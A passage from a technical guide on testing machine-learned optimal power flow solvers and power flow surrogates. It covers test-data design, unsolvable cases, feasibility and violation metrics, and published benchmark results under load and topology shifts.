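| Generator prices | Past offers, fuel prices | Prices of other generators with the same fuel |
| Line limits | Seasonal or hourly ratings | Temperature, and so load |

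Popli and colleagues recommend using the archives of operators' SCADA systems, which collect measurements from across the grid, to guide the design of test data. Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) used such an archive from Hydro-Québec in *GENCO*, a paper on a neural network for several grid calculations. They extracted the topology and power flows at 30-minute intervals for all of 2024. A record like this gives the ranges directly and shows which loads and topologies occurred together.

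A tester without such records could use the load range from a public dataset, but these ranges are often set using the reference solver. For *PGLearn*, Klamkin and colleagues raise all loads in steps of 10% until the problem becomes infeasible, then use the last feasible level as the top of a range 40 percentage points wide. This range is 60% to 100% of the loads in the published snapshot for a 300-bus grid, and 90% to 130% for a grid modelled on the US Midwest. These ranges depend on how much load the grid model can serve, and the real grid may operate mostly within a small part of them.

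Planned outages come from the maintenance schedule, while forced outages can happen at any time. Outages in published datasets are usually drawn at random using a simple rule. *CANOS* (2024), which presents a learned AC-OPF solver, chooses between a generator outage and a branch (line or transformer) outage with equal probability, then picks uniformly within that group. On a 118-bus grid with 54 generators and 186 branches, this rule would select each eligible generator more than three times as often as each branch. The rule never removes a generator at the slack bus, so that outage needs a separate test.

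Testing only one outage at a time may also not be enough. *gridfm-datakit-v1* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool for generating grid data, states that ten or more branches can change status on a real grid in one day. Klamkin and colleagues note that their own data don't include the switching of several lines or the rearrangement of substations. The switching log shows which of these combinations the operator uses.

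Past prices can be a poor guide to future ones. Popli and colleagues chose their cost increases with the gas prices of 2022 in mind, and any range based on records from a calm year would have excluded those prices. It makes sense to extend the price range well beyond the record and to label which prices fall outside it.

### Generating loads that resemble real ones

Lovett, Zgubič and colleagues (2024), in *OPFData*, released a very large collection of solved AC-OPF cases. They multiply each load by its own random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, so the changes largely cancel out in the total. For *n* loads of equal size, the standard deviation of total demand, as a share of its mean, is:

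$$
\frac{0.4/\sqrt{12}}{\sqrt n}\approx\frac{0.115}{\sqrt n}
$$

The 118-bus grid has 99 loads, so the standard deviation of its total load is about 1.2%. Almost every sample therefore has a total load within about 3.5% of the snapshot's, even though individual loads vary by up to 20%. With 673 loads, as in a 1,354-bus European grid, the standard deviation falls below 0.5%. Real loads differ in size, which widens the spread somewhat, but a thousand such cases would still test the solver at nearly the same total load.

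*OPF-Learn* (Joswig-Jones, Baker and Zamzam, 2021) samples from the whole set of loads that the grid can serve, so it reaches corners of the feasible region that adding noise to a load snapshot would never reach. It starts with a larger convex set that contains all feasible loads and draws points uniformly from it. When a point is infeasible, it uses a relaxed version of the dispatch problem to cut a piece off the set, so later draws are less likely to be infeasible.

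Many of those corners are operating conditions that never occur on the grid. Puech and colleagues object that the loads have no realistic relation to one another and that their power factors vary too much. Sampling the feasible region also takes a great deal of computation on large grids. The published data contain 10,000 samples for each of five grids, none with more than 118 buses. They are useful for checking whether a solver has weak spots, but the share of failures is a poor guide to how often it would fail in operation.

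*PGLearn* varies loads with a common factor and local noise, which produces a wide range of total load. The collection also includes a year of synthetic hourly data for two large grids, and Klamkin and colleagues interpolate this data to five- and ten-minute intervals. With these series, a tester can follow a solver through a morning ramp, which isn't possible with independent samples.

The gridfm-datakit tool replaces the common random factor with a measured load profile for a whole region, such as the hourly load of Texas, and keeps the local noise. It still rescales the profile to fit below the load at which the reference solver stops converging, so the real data determine the shape of the load curve but not its level. All loads also follow the same regional curve, so the loads of a night-shift factory and a daytime office district would rise and fall together, apart from the noise.

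Prices should be chosen as carefully as loads. Most public OPF collections keep generation costs fixed, so the cheap generators run at full output in most samples. The gridfm-datakit tool can swap costs among generators or scale them at random. Puech and colleagues used normalised entropy to measure how widely each variable spreads over its possible values. Active generation had 2.3 times as much spread in the tool's data as in *PGLearn*, and 2.8 times as much as in *OPFData*. Some of that difference comes from changes to the lines' electrical properties. Swapping costs can give one gas plant a very low price and its neighbour a very high one, whereas a rise in the gas price affects both. A test set should include both patterns, with results reported separately for each.

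| Collection or tool | Loads | Outages | Prices | Largest grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPFData | Independent noise of ±20% | Up to one | Fixed | 13,659 buses |
| OPF-Learn | Uniform over the feasible region | None | Fixed | 118 buses |
| PGLearn | Common factor and local noise | Up to one | Fixed | 23,643 buses |
| gridfm-datakit (OPF) | Real regional profile and local noise | Any number | Swapped or rescaled | 10,000 buses |
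| PF∆ (power flow) | Uniform over loads that solve | Up to two | Swapped | 2,000 buses |

Puech and colleagues compared 15,000 Hydro-Québec snapshots with 15,000 synthetic cases from gridfm-datakit for the same grid. The entropy of most variables matched closely, though real reactive loads varied slightly more. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the synthetic data resembles real operating conditions, and it comes from the team that built the tool. Entropy here describes the spread of one variable at a time, so two datasets can match on it even if loads, prices and outages coincide in different ways. Puech and colleagues also note that nobody has established a measure of similarity between synthetic and real operating conditions.

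With real records, the simplest way to keep the correlations is to copy whole snapshots, taking the loads, running generators, prices and topology from the same half-hour. Drawing each from its own range loses relations such as the one Popli and colleagues mention, where some lines are opened at light load to prevent high voltages. The tester can then add noise to each snapshot to produce variations. Neighbouring half-hours are nearly identical, so a random shuffle would put near-copies of the training cases into the test. Whole weeks should therefore go either to training or to testing.

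### Combining the factors and going beyond the range

On a small grid, it is practical to test every combination of load level, price level and outage, although the number of cases grows quickly. The 118-bus grid has 240 possible single outages. Together with the intact grid, four load levels and three price levels, these give 2,892 combinations. Based on the timings for gridfm-datakit, each solved AC-OPF case on this grid takes about 0.84 seconds of computing, so the full set would take about 40 minutes on one processor core. Adding every pair of outages increases the total to 347,052 cases and about 81 hours. On a 10,000-bus grid, a single case takes over a minute, so the tester has to choose a sample.

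It helps to test the solver on two separate sets of cases. The first includes each condition as often as it occurs in the operating records, and provides an estimate of how often the solver fails. The second includes rare combinations of conditions as often as common ones, to show where the solver fails. The number of cases needed for the estimate depends on the deployment decision.

Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025) combined the factors in *PF∆*, a collection of 859,800 solved power flow cases on six grids with 14 to 2,000 buses. For each case, they drew loads with the OPF-Learn method, switched off up to two lines or generators, and swapped generation costs. They also added cases close to the point where the power flow equations stop having a solution. To find these, they scaled up loads and generation together in small steps, used each solution as the starting point for the next,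 and stopped where the solution curve turned back.

Their tests concern power flow surrogates. The measure is power mismatch, the amount by which the predicted voltages fail to balance power at a bus, in multiples of a fixed base power. On the 118-bus grid, the surrogate with the lowest errors overall was an adapted version of the *CANOS* model:

| Training cases (54,000 in each row) | Intact grid | One outage | Two outages | Near the solvability limit |
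|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact grid only | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 1.2 |
| Intact grid and one outage | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Intact grid, one and two outages | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Intact grid, one and two outages, with 50% of cases at or approaching the limit | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.88 |

Training on single outages also removed most of the extra error for double outages. Cases near the limit remained hard whatever the training data. Making them half of the training set lowered their error by about as much as it varies between training runs, and doubled the error in ordinary cases. Rivera and colleagues also trained on only 18,000 cases spread over all three topology groups. This surrogate's error for single outages was 0.46, compared with 0.76 after training on three times as many intact-grid cases. A second model did slightly better with the varied data, but a third did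 better with the larger intact-grid set.

An average over all cases can hide a large difference between ordinary and stressed conditions, so each group needs its own score. When a vendor retrains a solver on difficult cases, testers also have reason to repeat the tests under ordinary conditions.

PF∆ can supply loads and topologies for testing a dispatch solver, but not the reference dispatches. When Rivera and colleagues generated the data, they removed the limits on line flows and several other quantities, because a power flow surrogate has to handle cases that violate those limits. Puech and colleagues found at least one overload in every PF∆ scenario they examined. To get reference dispatches, a tester would have to solve each case again with all limits in place, and many cases would have no feasible dispatch.

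The power flow mode of gridfm-datakit is closer to what happens after a hidden change. It finds the cheapest dispatch for the intact grid, applies an outage and recalculates the flows without changing the dispatch. In a sample with at most one outage per scenario, 79% of the scenarios had at least one overloaded branch. A learned solver that copied the reference solver perfectly but wasn't given the outages as input would cause the same overloads. Comparing its dispatch with the one the reference solver computes for the new topology shows how many of these overloads could have been avoided by redispatch.

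To test beyond the operating range, the tester can start from a case inside it and change one condition at a time, for example by raising the load in steps of 2% until no feasible dispatch remains. This shows how far outside the range the solver starts to break limits and whether the violations grow slowly or suddenly. A search for the worst cases can start from the points where the solver looks weakest.

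### Cases that the reference solver cannot solve

Leaving out the cases that the reference solver can't solve makes a test set easier than the conditions the learned solver will meet, because it mainly removes heavy loads and severe outages. Leaving them out of the training set is reasonable, since they have no dispatch to imitate. *PGLearn* sets a case aside if any of its three OPF formulations fails, even if the AC problem has a solution.

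Suppose a tester applies each of the five possible outages to the three-bus grid from the previous section, with loads spread evenly from 100 to 140 MW. Practically all cases in which line 1-3 or line 2-3 is out are infeasible and drop out of the test, as does the half of the cases without generator 1 in which the load is above 120 MW. This removes half of all cases. The tester could still call the rest an N-1 test, although it would contain almost no cases in which either of the lines that lead to the load is out.

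Conventional programs can also fail on many solvable cases. Rivera and colleagues ran a standard Newton-Raphson program on test cases they had already solved by other means, starting with every voltage at its nominal value. It converged in 95% of the cases on the 57-bus grid, 66% on the 118-bus grid, 43% on the 500-bus grid and none on the 2,000-bus grid. Keeping only the cases this program could solve would have removed about a third of the 118-bus test set.

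It is better to keep every case and label it:

- **Feasible.** The reference solver returns a dispatch, and a power flow calculation confirms that it breaks no limit.
- **No feasible dispatch.** There is a proof. In the DC problem, the linear program itself can provide one. In the AC problem, a relaxed version can. Relaxing the equations enlarges the set of allowed solutions, so if even the relaxed problem has none, neither does the original.
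- **Unresolved.** The solver failed and nobody has proved that a feasible dispatch doesn't exist.

Before accepting the last label, the tester should try other starting points, try a different solver, and move gradually towards the case from a similar one that did solve. The learned solver can also settle some of these cases, because a dispatch that passes the power flow check shows that the case is feasible.

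The tester then calculates the feasibility rate over only the feasible cases and reports the number of cases in each of the other two groups beside it. If there are many unresolved cases, the tester should calculate the rate again, counting each of them as a failure. Cases with no feasible dispatch are still useful, because they show whether anything raises an alarm when the learned solver returns an answer anyway. For these cases, the reference solver can run again with a large penalty in place of each hard limit, as MISO's program does, to find the smallest violation possible. *OPFLearnData* (Joswig-Jones, Zamzam and Baker, 2021) provides its infeasible samples in separate files, which testers can use. Rivera and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet measures whether a model can recognise when a power flow case has no solution.

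### A test matrix for the three-bus grid

Suppose the records for the three-bus grid show loads from 90 to 165 MW, prices from $20 to $50 for generator 1, and a constant price of $40 for generator 2. The maintenance plan takes line 1-2 out of service once a year, and any other line or generator can fail. The tester adds a load of 185 MW to go beyond the recorded range. Each cell gives the cheapest feasible dispatch in MW, with generator 1's output first. A † marks cases where a feasible dispatch exists but the learned solver, which always assigns the whole load to generator 1, returns an unsafe or impossible one.

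| Out of service | Generator 1's price | 90 MW | 140 MW | 165 MW | 185 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 | 90, 0 | 140, 0 | 135, 30 † | None |
| Nothing | $50 | 0, 90 | 40, 100 | 90, 75 † | None |
| Line 1-2 | $20 | 90, 0 | 100, 40 † | 100, 65 † | None |
| Line 1-2 | $50 | 10, 80 | 60, 80 † | 85, 80 † | None |
| Line 1-3 | Either | None | None | None | None |
| Line 2-3 | $20 | 90, 0 | None | None | None |
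| Line 2-3 | $50 | 0, 90 | None | None | None |
| Generator 1 | Either | 0, 90 † | None | None | None |
| Generator 2 | Either | 90, 0 | 140, 0 | None | None |

With both prices counted in every row, the matrix has 48 cases, of which only 20 have a feasible dispatch. The learned solver is safe in 12 of those 20, a feasibility rate of 60%. The rate is 80% at 90 MW, 67% at 140 MW and zero at 165 MW, so the tester could get an overall rate anywhere from zero to 80% by choosing how many cases to run at each load. The tester should instead weight each load by how often it occurs in the records. If the load exceeds 150 MW on only a few evenings a year, the 165 MW cases should count for little in the estimate of how often the solver fails, but the report still has to state that the solver failed every time at that load.

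The four load levels also miss the bends in the correct dispatch. When generator 1 costs $20, these bends are at 150 MW on the intact grid and 100 MW without line 1-2. Testing loads a few megawatts above and below each bend would show where the solver's answers become unsafe.

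## Measuring whether a dispatch is safe

Anyone can check a dispatch on the three-bus grid by hand, but on a real grid the tester needs a program that calculates the voltages and flows each dispatch would produce and compares them with the limits. The reference solver's dispatches are worth checking this way first. Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026), in *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, scored three conventional programs on a synthetic 500-bus grid modelled on South Carolina. Solutions from two of them never broke a line limit, but those from the third, PIPS, did so in 98.8% of cases, although PIPS had reported success. A tester using PIPS as the reference would have needed to resolve this discrepancy before scoring anything else.

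### Running the power flow calculation

Some learned solvers predict more than a dispatch, including the voltage and angle at every bus and the reactive output of every generator. The tester should keep only the generator outputs and voltage setpoints that a power flow calculation takes as inputs, and calculate the rest from them. Liu and colleagues score every AC method this way. On their 118-bus grid, one model's direct predictions of reactive output were off by 3.1% on average, but the reactive outputs calculated from its dispatch were off by 8.4%. Training had moved each prediction towards the reference solution without making the predictions consistent with one another.

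Kemabonta and colleagues checked the predicted voltages and angles directly, and their results show that these can be misleading. They tested GridSFM, a pretrained Microsoft model that predicts a complete AC-OPF solution, on a synthetic 2,000-bus grid modelled on Texas. None of its predictions broke a voltage or generator limit, but before any extra training, the worst bus in a typical case was out of balance by 648 MW. The grid could not operate in the predicted state, so the lack of voltage violations cannot be used to judge the voltages the dispatch would produce.

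Small errors in voltage angles can cause large power imbalances. In the DC model, the flow on a line is the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends divided by its reactance. Suppose the reactance is 0.01 per unit on a 100 MW base, and a power flow surrogate gets both angles wrong by 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. The flow is wrong by 200 MW if the errors have opposite signs, but the errors cancel if they have the same sign.

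In *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent*, Kim, Conrad and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in four surrogates for a 2,224-bus model of the British grid. Their baseline always predicted each bus's average voltage and angle. After they subtracted one surrogate's average error at each bus, its voltage errors were 40% smaller than the baseline's and its angle errors were about a ninth as large, but its average power imbalance was still 38% larger.

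If the power flow calculation does not converge, the tester should retry from another starting point, and count the dispatch as a failure if the retries also fail. Afrin and Ardakanian count non-convergence as infeasible, while Liu and colleagues calculate their AC scores from converged cases only and report the convergence rate separately. On the 300-bus grid, their graph neural network has an average cost gap of 0.06%, but this covers only the 37.8% of cases that converged.

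Leaving out the cases that don't converge can reverse a comparison between solvers. Suppose solver A's dispatches converge in 600 of 1,000 cases, and 570 of those break no limit. Solver B's dispatches converge in all 1,000 cases, and 900 break no limit. Among converged cases, A looks better, at 95% against B's 90%. Over all 1,000 cases, A is safe in 57% and B in 90%.

### Limits and tolerances

The tester next checks the active and reactive output of every generator, including the slack generator, the voltage at every bus, and the flow at both ends of every line and transformer. Each check needs a tolerance, because even conventional programs meet limits only to within a small numerical error. Published tolerances differ considerably:

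| Check | Afrin and Ardakanian | Kemabonta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.001 per unit | 0.0001 per unit |
| Line loading | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Generator output | 0.1% of the limit (at least 10⁻⁶ MW or Mvar) | 0.1 MW or Mvar |
| Power balance | Power flow must converge | No pass mark |

A sensible tolerance is larger than the reference solver's numerical error and smaller than any violation the operator would act on. The tester should set it before seeing the results.

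A line limit can apply to current or to apparent power, which combines active and reactive power. Afrin and Ardakanian use current, and Kemabonta and colleagues use apparent power. At a voltage of 1.05 per unit, a line at its current limit carries 5% more apparent power than its nominal rating. If the reference solver uses one form and the checking program uses the other, the check can reject safe dispatches and miss real overloads.

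*Physics-Informed Graph Learning Acceleration for Large-Scale AC-OPF with Topology Changes* (2026) reports the share of buses, generators and lines that stay within their limits. If every dispatch overloads exactly one line in a 1,000-line grid, that share is 99.9% for lines, but the feasibility rate (the share of dispatches that satisfy every limit) is zero.

### Violations and feasibility rates

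For test case *k* and line *j*, the overload is the amount by which the flow *S* exceeds the line's limit:

$$
v_{kj}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{S_{kj}}{S_j^{\max}}-1\right)\times 100\%
$$

With *N* cases and *M* lines, there are three common ways to summarise the overloads:

$$
\text{average}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{k}\sum_{j}v_{kj},\qquad
\text{mean of maxima}=\frac1N\sum_{k}\max_j v_{kj},\qquad
\text{largest}=\max_{k,j}v_{kj}
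$$

The same summaries work for voltages and generator outputs, with violations measured in per unit, MW or Mvar. *Scaling Laws of Machine Learning for Optimal Power Flow* (2026) uses the mean of maxima. *Test Time Training for AC Power Flow Surrogates* (2025) reports both the average and the largest violation for each type of limit.

The feasibility rate counts whole dispatches:

$$
F=\frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}I_k
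$$

Here *I* is 1 if the power flow calculation converges and every violation is within its tolerance, and 0 otherwise. *N* counts every test case that has a feasible dispatch, even if the power flow calculation doesn't converge for the learned solver's dispatch.

Suppose a tester runs two solvers on 100 cases for a grid with ten lines. Solver C overloads one line by 50% in one case and breaks no other limit. Solver D overloads all ten lines by 0.05% in every case.

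| Measure | Solver C | Solver D |
|---|---|---|
| Average overload | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Mean of maxima | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Largest overload | 50% | 0.05% |
| Feasibility rate, 0.1% tolerance | 99% | 100% |
| Feasibility rate, 0.01% tolerance | 99% | 0% |

Solvers C and D have the same average, although C's one bad dispatch could trip a line and D's overloads are too small to matter. Their feasibility rates differ only at the tighter tolerance, where C scores higher despite being less safe.

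Averages hide severe errors in real tests too. When Kim and colleagues applied line outages to one of their surrogates, most power imbalances stayed close to their previous size, but the largest ones grew. Errors can also cancel out in a system-wide average. If one bus has 50 MW too much and another has 50 MW too little, the average error is zero. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) therefore takes the absolute error at each bus before averaging.

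A feasibility rate can't help compare models when they all score zero. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, changed how they trained four models for a 500-bus grid and lowered the 95th percentile of constraint violations in all four. Every prediction was still infeasible, so the feasibility rate stayed at zero.

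They also checked whether a model gives the same answer when only the description of the grid changes, such as the numbering of the buses. All 17 model configurations failed at least six of 13 such checks. Only two of the 17 were trained models, and a different answer isn't necessarily unsafe. Still, a feasibility rate measured on one data file may not hold for an operator's system that lists the same equipment in another order. Testers can check this by renumbering the equipment in a few hundred test cases, which takes little effort and doesn't require a reference solver.

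### Prediction error and cost gap

Prediction error measures the distance between the learned dispatch and the reference dispatch, marked with an asterisk:

$$
e=\frac{\sum_k\sum_i|\hat P_{ki}-P^{*}_{ki}|}{\sum_k\sum_i|P^{*}_{ki}|}\times100\%
$$

The index *i* runs over the generators. This measure helps find faults in training, but it is a poor indicator of safety. On the three-bus grid, the solver that ignores prices has an error of 143% at a load of 140 MW when generator 1 costs $50, but its dispatch is safe. At 165 MW and the original prices, its error is only 36%, but its dispatch overloads a line by 10%.

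The cost gap for one case is:

$$
g_k=\frac{C(\hat P_k)-C(P^{*}_k)}{C(P^{*}_k)}\times100\%
$$

The tester should average it only over cases in which both dispatches are feasible, because breaking a limit usually saves money. Kemabonta and colleagues included infeasible predictions and also removed the sign, so their gap doesn't show whether a prediction was cheaper or dearer than the reference. They trained GridSFM further on 100 or 1,000 solved cases for the Texas grid:

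| Extra training cases | Median cost gap | Cases with an overload | Median imbalance at the worst bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44% | 24.1% | 89 MW |
| 1,000 | 1.36% | 17.9% | 56 MW |

Anyone choosing between the two by cost gap would pick the one that overloads lines more often.

Averaging over feasible cases creates a different problem, as Afrin and Ardakanian point out, because the averages before and after correction can cover different cases. One solver's dispatches cost 2% more than the conventional solver's before correction and 4% less afterwards, but only 46% of them were feasible before correction, compared with all of them afterwards. To measure how correction affected cost, a tester would have to compare the cases that were feasible both times.

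### The Delft study and its thresholds

*Beyond Accuracy*, a study from Delft University of Technology, shows how much a feasibility rate can depend on its thresholds. The study covers eight power flow surrogates, so its rates measure how well predicted network states satisfy the network equations, not what share of dispatches are safe.

The team started with the IEEE 14-bus test grid and produced 50 topologies by changing more and more of its connections. They combined these with six load patterns: the training pattern, high, low, more variable, unevenly distributed and correlated between buses. Three surrogates received the grid as a graph, and the other five received only the loads. The study has four cases:

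1. Train on the original topology and test on all 50, with similar loads.
2. Train and test on a mixture of all 50 topologies.
3. Train on the original topology and load pattern, then test on all 50 topologies with shifted loads.
4. Train as in case 3, but test only on the 20 topologies furthest from the original, with shifted loads.

The team describes case 3 as a load shift, but the test set for case 3 also varies the topology, so it can't isolate the effect of load.

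For each predicted state, they calculated the power injected at every load bus and compared it with the true value:

$$
\Delta_{\text{balance}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i|\hat S_i-S_i^{*}|^2}{\sum_i|S_i^{\text{load}}|^2}}
$$

A similar ratio, the flow gap, compares the predicted line flows with the correct ones. A state counts as feasible if both gaps are below their thresholds, every voltage is between 0.85 and 1.15 per unit, and the voltage differences around each loop of the network sum to zero.

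| Level | Largest balance gap | Largest flow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Practical | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Relaxed | 8.00 | 3.00 |

The published results give the practical and relaxed rates but not the strict ones. In case 4, the practical rate was zero for all eight surrogates. The other main results, in percent, were:

| Surrogate | Practical, case 1 | Practical, case 2 | Practical, case 3 | Relaxed, case 1 | Relaxed, case 3 | Relaxed, case 4 |
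|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerFlowNet (graph) | 9.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 | 47.5 | 5.1 |
| Graph Transformer | 18.0 | 19.3 | 5.9 | 78.5 | 47.8 | 21.0 |
| Node-wise network (graph) | 18.1 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 79.7 | 61.8 | 42.2 |
| Physics-informed, full network matrix | 19.4 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 86.4 | 41.8 | 4.9 |
| Physics-informed, learned matrix | 21.8 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 86.4 | 41.9 | 4.9 |
| Load-only network | 20.5 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 86.7 | 41.4 | 5.0 |
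| Load-only Transformer | 20.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 86.4 | 42.0 | 5.0 |
| Load-only residual network | 17.4 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 87.0 | 41.7 | 4.9 |

The threshold even changes the ranking. In case 3, the node-wise network has the lowest practical rate and the highest relaxed rate.

The "practical" level allows large errors. A balance gap of 2.0 means that the typical error at a load bus is twice the typical load, so a bus with a 10 MW load could be wrong by 20 MW. On a grid whose generators all hold the same voltage, a surrogate could predict that voltage and the same angle at every bus, which would mean that no power flows anywhere. Ignoring small effects such as line capacitance, this prediction would have a balance gap of 1.0 and, in a case with average load, a flow gap of at most 1.0, so it would count as practically feasible.

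The other two conditions add little. The loop condition always holds when the program calculates it from bus voltages, because each voltage is added once and subtracted once. The voltage range is wider than the 0.90 to 1.10 that Kemabonta and colleagues use. No condition compares a line's flow with its rating, so a feasible state in this study can still overload a line.

All eight surrogates scored zero in case 4 at the practical level, so they would also score zero at the strict level. The thresholds are so loose that even a high rate would prove little, which makes a zero strong evidence of failure. The result covers one small grid with moderate load changes, and on that grid none of these surrogates could be trusted to check a dispatch under the combined shift.

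Training on mixed topologies raised the practical rate by about two points for PowerFlowNet and one point for the Graph Transformer, and lowered it for the other six. The team attributes the drops to larger errors, because the task was harder but the number of training passes stayed the same. For the five surrogates that receive only loads, another likely cause is that their inputs don't show changes in topology.

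### What a test report should contain

At a minimum, a test report should state the tolerance for each type of limit and then give the following for each group of operating conditions:

- the number of cases with a feasible dispatch, without one, and unresolved
- the feasibility rate
- the number of dispatches for which the power flow calculation found no answer
- the largest violation of each type of limit, and the case in which it occurred
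- the average cost gap over cases in which both dispatches are feasible, and how many cases that is

For the three-bus solver and the 48-case matrix in the previous section, with a line tolerance of 0.1%, the main results look like this:

| Out of service | Cases with a feasible dispatch | Cases without one | Feasibility rate | Largest overload | Average cost gap (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
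| Nothing | 6 | 2 | 67% | 10% | 10.4% (4) |
| Line 1-2 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 65% | 10.8% (2) |
| Line 1-3 | 0 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Line 2-3 | 2 | 6 | 100% | None | 12.5% (2) |
| Generator 1 | 2 | 6 | 0% | No valid result | – |
| Generator 2 | 4 | 4 | 100% | None | 0% (4) |

The largest-overload figure includes only cases with a feasible dispatch. When generator 1 is out, the solver assigns the whole load to a generator that isn't running, so both dispatches count as failures. The two rows at 100% cover six cases in total, far too few to support a decision to deploy.

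## Test results under changed loads and prices

When loads change, some learned solvers still return a feasible dispatch almost every time, while others break a limit in every test case. Published results differ this much partly because the solvers differ, and partly because the tests change different things and measure the effects differently. There is much less evidence on price changes.

### The methods and data in ML-OPF-Bench

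Liu and colleagues tested 11 DC methods and 12 AC methods in the same way, using the same training data for every method on a given grid. They started from published snapshots of three grids, with 30, 118 and 300 buses, and added normally distributed noise to the loads. For each grid they generated 50,000 load cases and kept those the reference solver could solve. From these they drew 10,000 cases for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

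The methods come from the three families described earlier. The plain regression models are a linear formula, an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers, and a graph neural network. The penalty family has one model with fixed penalties, one with adjusted penalties, one trained on the conditions for an optimal dispatch, and two trained mainly on generation cost. It also includes a reinforcement learning method, which tries out dispatches and receives a score based on their cost and violations.

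The DC hybrids are projection to the nearest feasible point and binding-limit prediction. The AC hybrids are binding-limit prediction, a correction for reactive power, and feasibility recovery, which solves the case with a conventional solver if the predicted dispatch breaks a limit.

Liu and colleagues trained all the methods under a common protocol and did not tune each one exhaustively, so a bad score may partly reflect poor tuning. One of the cost-trained methods had a prediction error of 103% on the 30-bus AC problem before any shift. The benchmark reports only average violations and gives no feasibility rate.

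On unshifted test cases, linear regression ranked first in DC and the ordinary neural network ranked first in AC. The ranking combines prediction error, total violations, cost gap and run time.

### Wider load variation on the 118-bus grid

Both shift tests use the 118-bus grid and models trained on loads with a standard deviation of 12%. In the first test, Liu and colleagues raised the standard deviation to 25% and left every limit unchanged. They then divided each new score by its value before the shift. The median ratio was about 3 in DC and 2 in AC, but these medians pool prediction errors, violations and cost gaps, so they don't mean that errors tripled or doubled.

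The DC results for seven of the methods show the separate effects. The overload columns give the worst line overload in each case, averaged over all cases. "Heavy load" refers to the second shift test.

| DC method | Error, no shift | Error, wider variation | Error, heavy load | Overload, no shift | Overload, wider variation | Overload, heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.0% | 2.1% | 79% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 146% |
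| Ordinary neural network | 0.7% | 1.5% | 78% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 146% |
| Fixed penalties | 0.4% | 0.8% | 66% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 212% |
| Adjusted penalties | 0.4% | 0.8% | 66% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 212% |
| Optimality conditions | 0.8% | 2.2% | 69% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 169% |
| Binding-limit prediction | 0.7% | 17% | 77% | 1.9% | 49% | 495% |
| Projection | 0.4% | 1.0% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most errors roughly doubled under the wider variation. Overloads grew faster, but from a low level. The ordinary neural network did worse in AC, where its prediction error rose from 0.3% to 1.5% and its average worst reactive power violation more than tripled.

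Binding-limit prediction was the exception. It chooses among combinations of binding limits that occurred in the training data, so it has no correct option when wider load variation produces a new combination. Its dispatches cost 11% less than the reference on average, which is consistent with the large overloads.

If the noise is independent at each of 99 equal loads, doubling it raises the standard deviation of total demand only from 1.2% to 2.5%. The test therefore provides a lot of evidence about how solvers handle loads shifting between buses, but little about how they handle an evening when the whole system is heavily loaded.

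### The heavy-load case

For the second test, Liu and colleagues took loads and operating limits from a heavily loaded, congested version of the same grid in PGLib, a public library of test grids. The ordinary neural network's prediction error rose from 0.711% to 78.020% in DC and from 0.306% to 87.063% in AC. In the average DC case, its dispatch loaded the worst line to about two and a half times the line's rating. The slack generator, which covers the gap between demand and the other generators' output, would have had to exceed its limit by about 1,800 MW, assuming one per-unit is the usual 100 MW.

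All the uncorrected methods performed poorly after the shift. The graph neural network's AC dispatches were so poor that the power flow calculation didn't converge for any of them. In DC, the five methods trained on penalties, optimality conditions or cost had larger total violations than the ordinary neural network. Reinforcement learning ranked last of the 11 DC methods before the shift but had the smallest error of the uncorrected ones after it, at 51%. Its worst line was still overloaded by 76% on average.

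The infeasible dispatches again looked like bargains. In DC, the ordinary neural network's answers appeared to cost 29% less than the reference solver's.

The test changed the limits as well as the loads, so these figures do not show the effect of heavy load alone. Most of the models receive only loads as inputs and had no information about the new limits. Five DC methods had exactly the same average generator violation, 2.06 per unit or about 206 MW, most likely because all five ran some generator at a limit that applied in training but had changed in the test.

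A tester could separate the effects of load and limits by running the heavy loads with the original limits, then ordinary loads with the new limits. Some of those cases may have no feasible dispatch, so they need the labels described earlier. Without these tests, nobody can say how much of the rise from 0.7% to 78% comes from load alone.

### The methods that re-optimised

Only projection and feasibility recovery kept violations low in the heavy-load case. Both ran an optimisation with the new limits after the neural network made its prediction. Adding a correction step was not enough by itself, since the AC method that corrects only reactive power had a prediction error of 78%, and its worst line was overloaded by 181% on average.

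The optimisation takes time. These are the average run times per case, in milliseconds:

| Test | Ordinary network, DC | Projection, DC | Ordinary network, AC | Recovery, AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses, no shift | 0.44 | 4.5 | 11 | 564 |
| 118 buses, heavy load | 0.45 | 7.4 | 13 | 600 |
| 300 buses, no shift | 0.46 | 11.3 | 18 | 1,553 |

The AC times for the ordinary network include the power flow calculation that turns its prediction into a full grid state.

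In the heavy-load case, projection made the DC dispatches safe, but they cost 3.8% more than the reference solver's, compared with 0.1% more before the shift. The cost rose because projection started from a prediction that was far from the optimum.

Recovery had zero error in the heavy-load case, but its scores measure the conventional solver's dispatches because every test case triggered that solver, even without a shift. When a hybrid method gets perfect results, a tester should check how often the learned dispatch was kept as the final result. If it never was, the operator would be running a neural network in addition to a full conventional solve.

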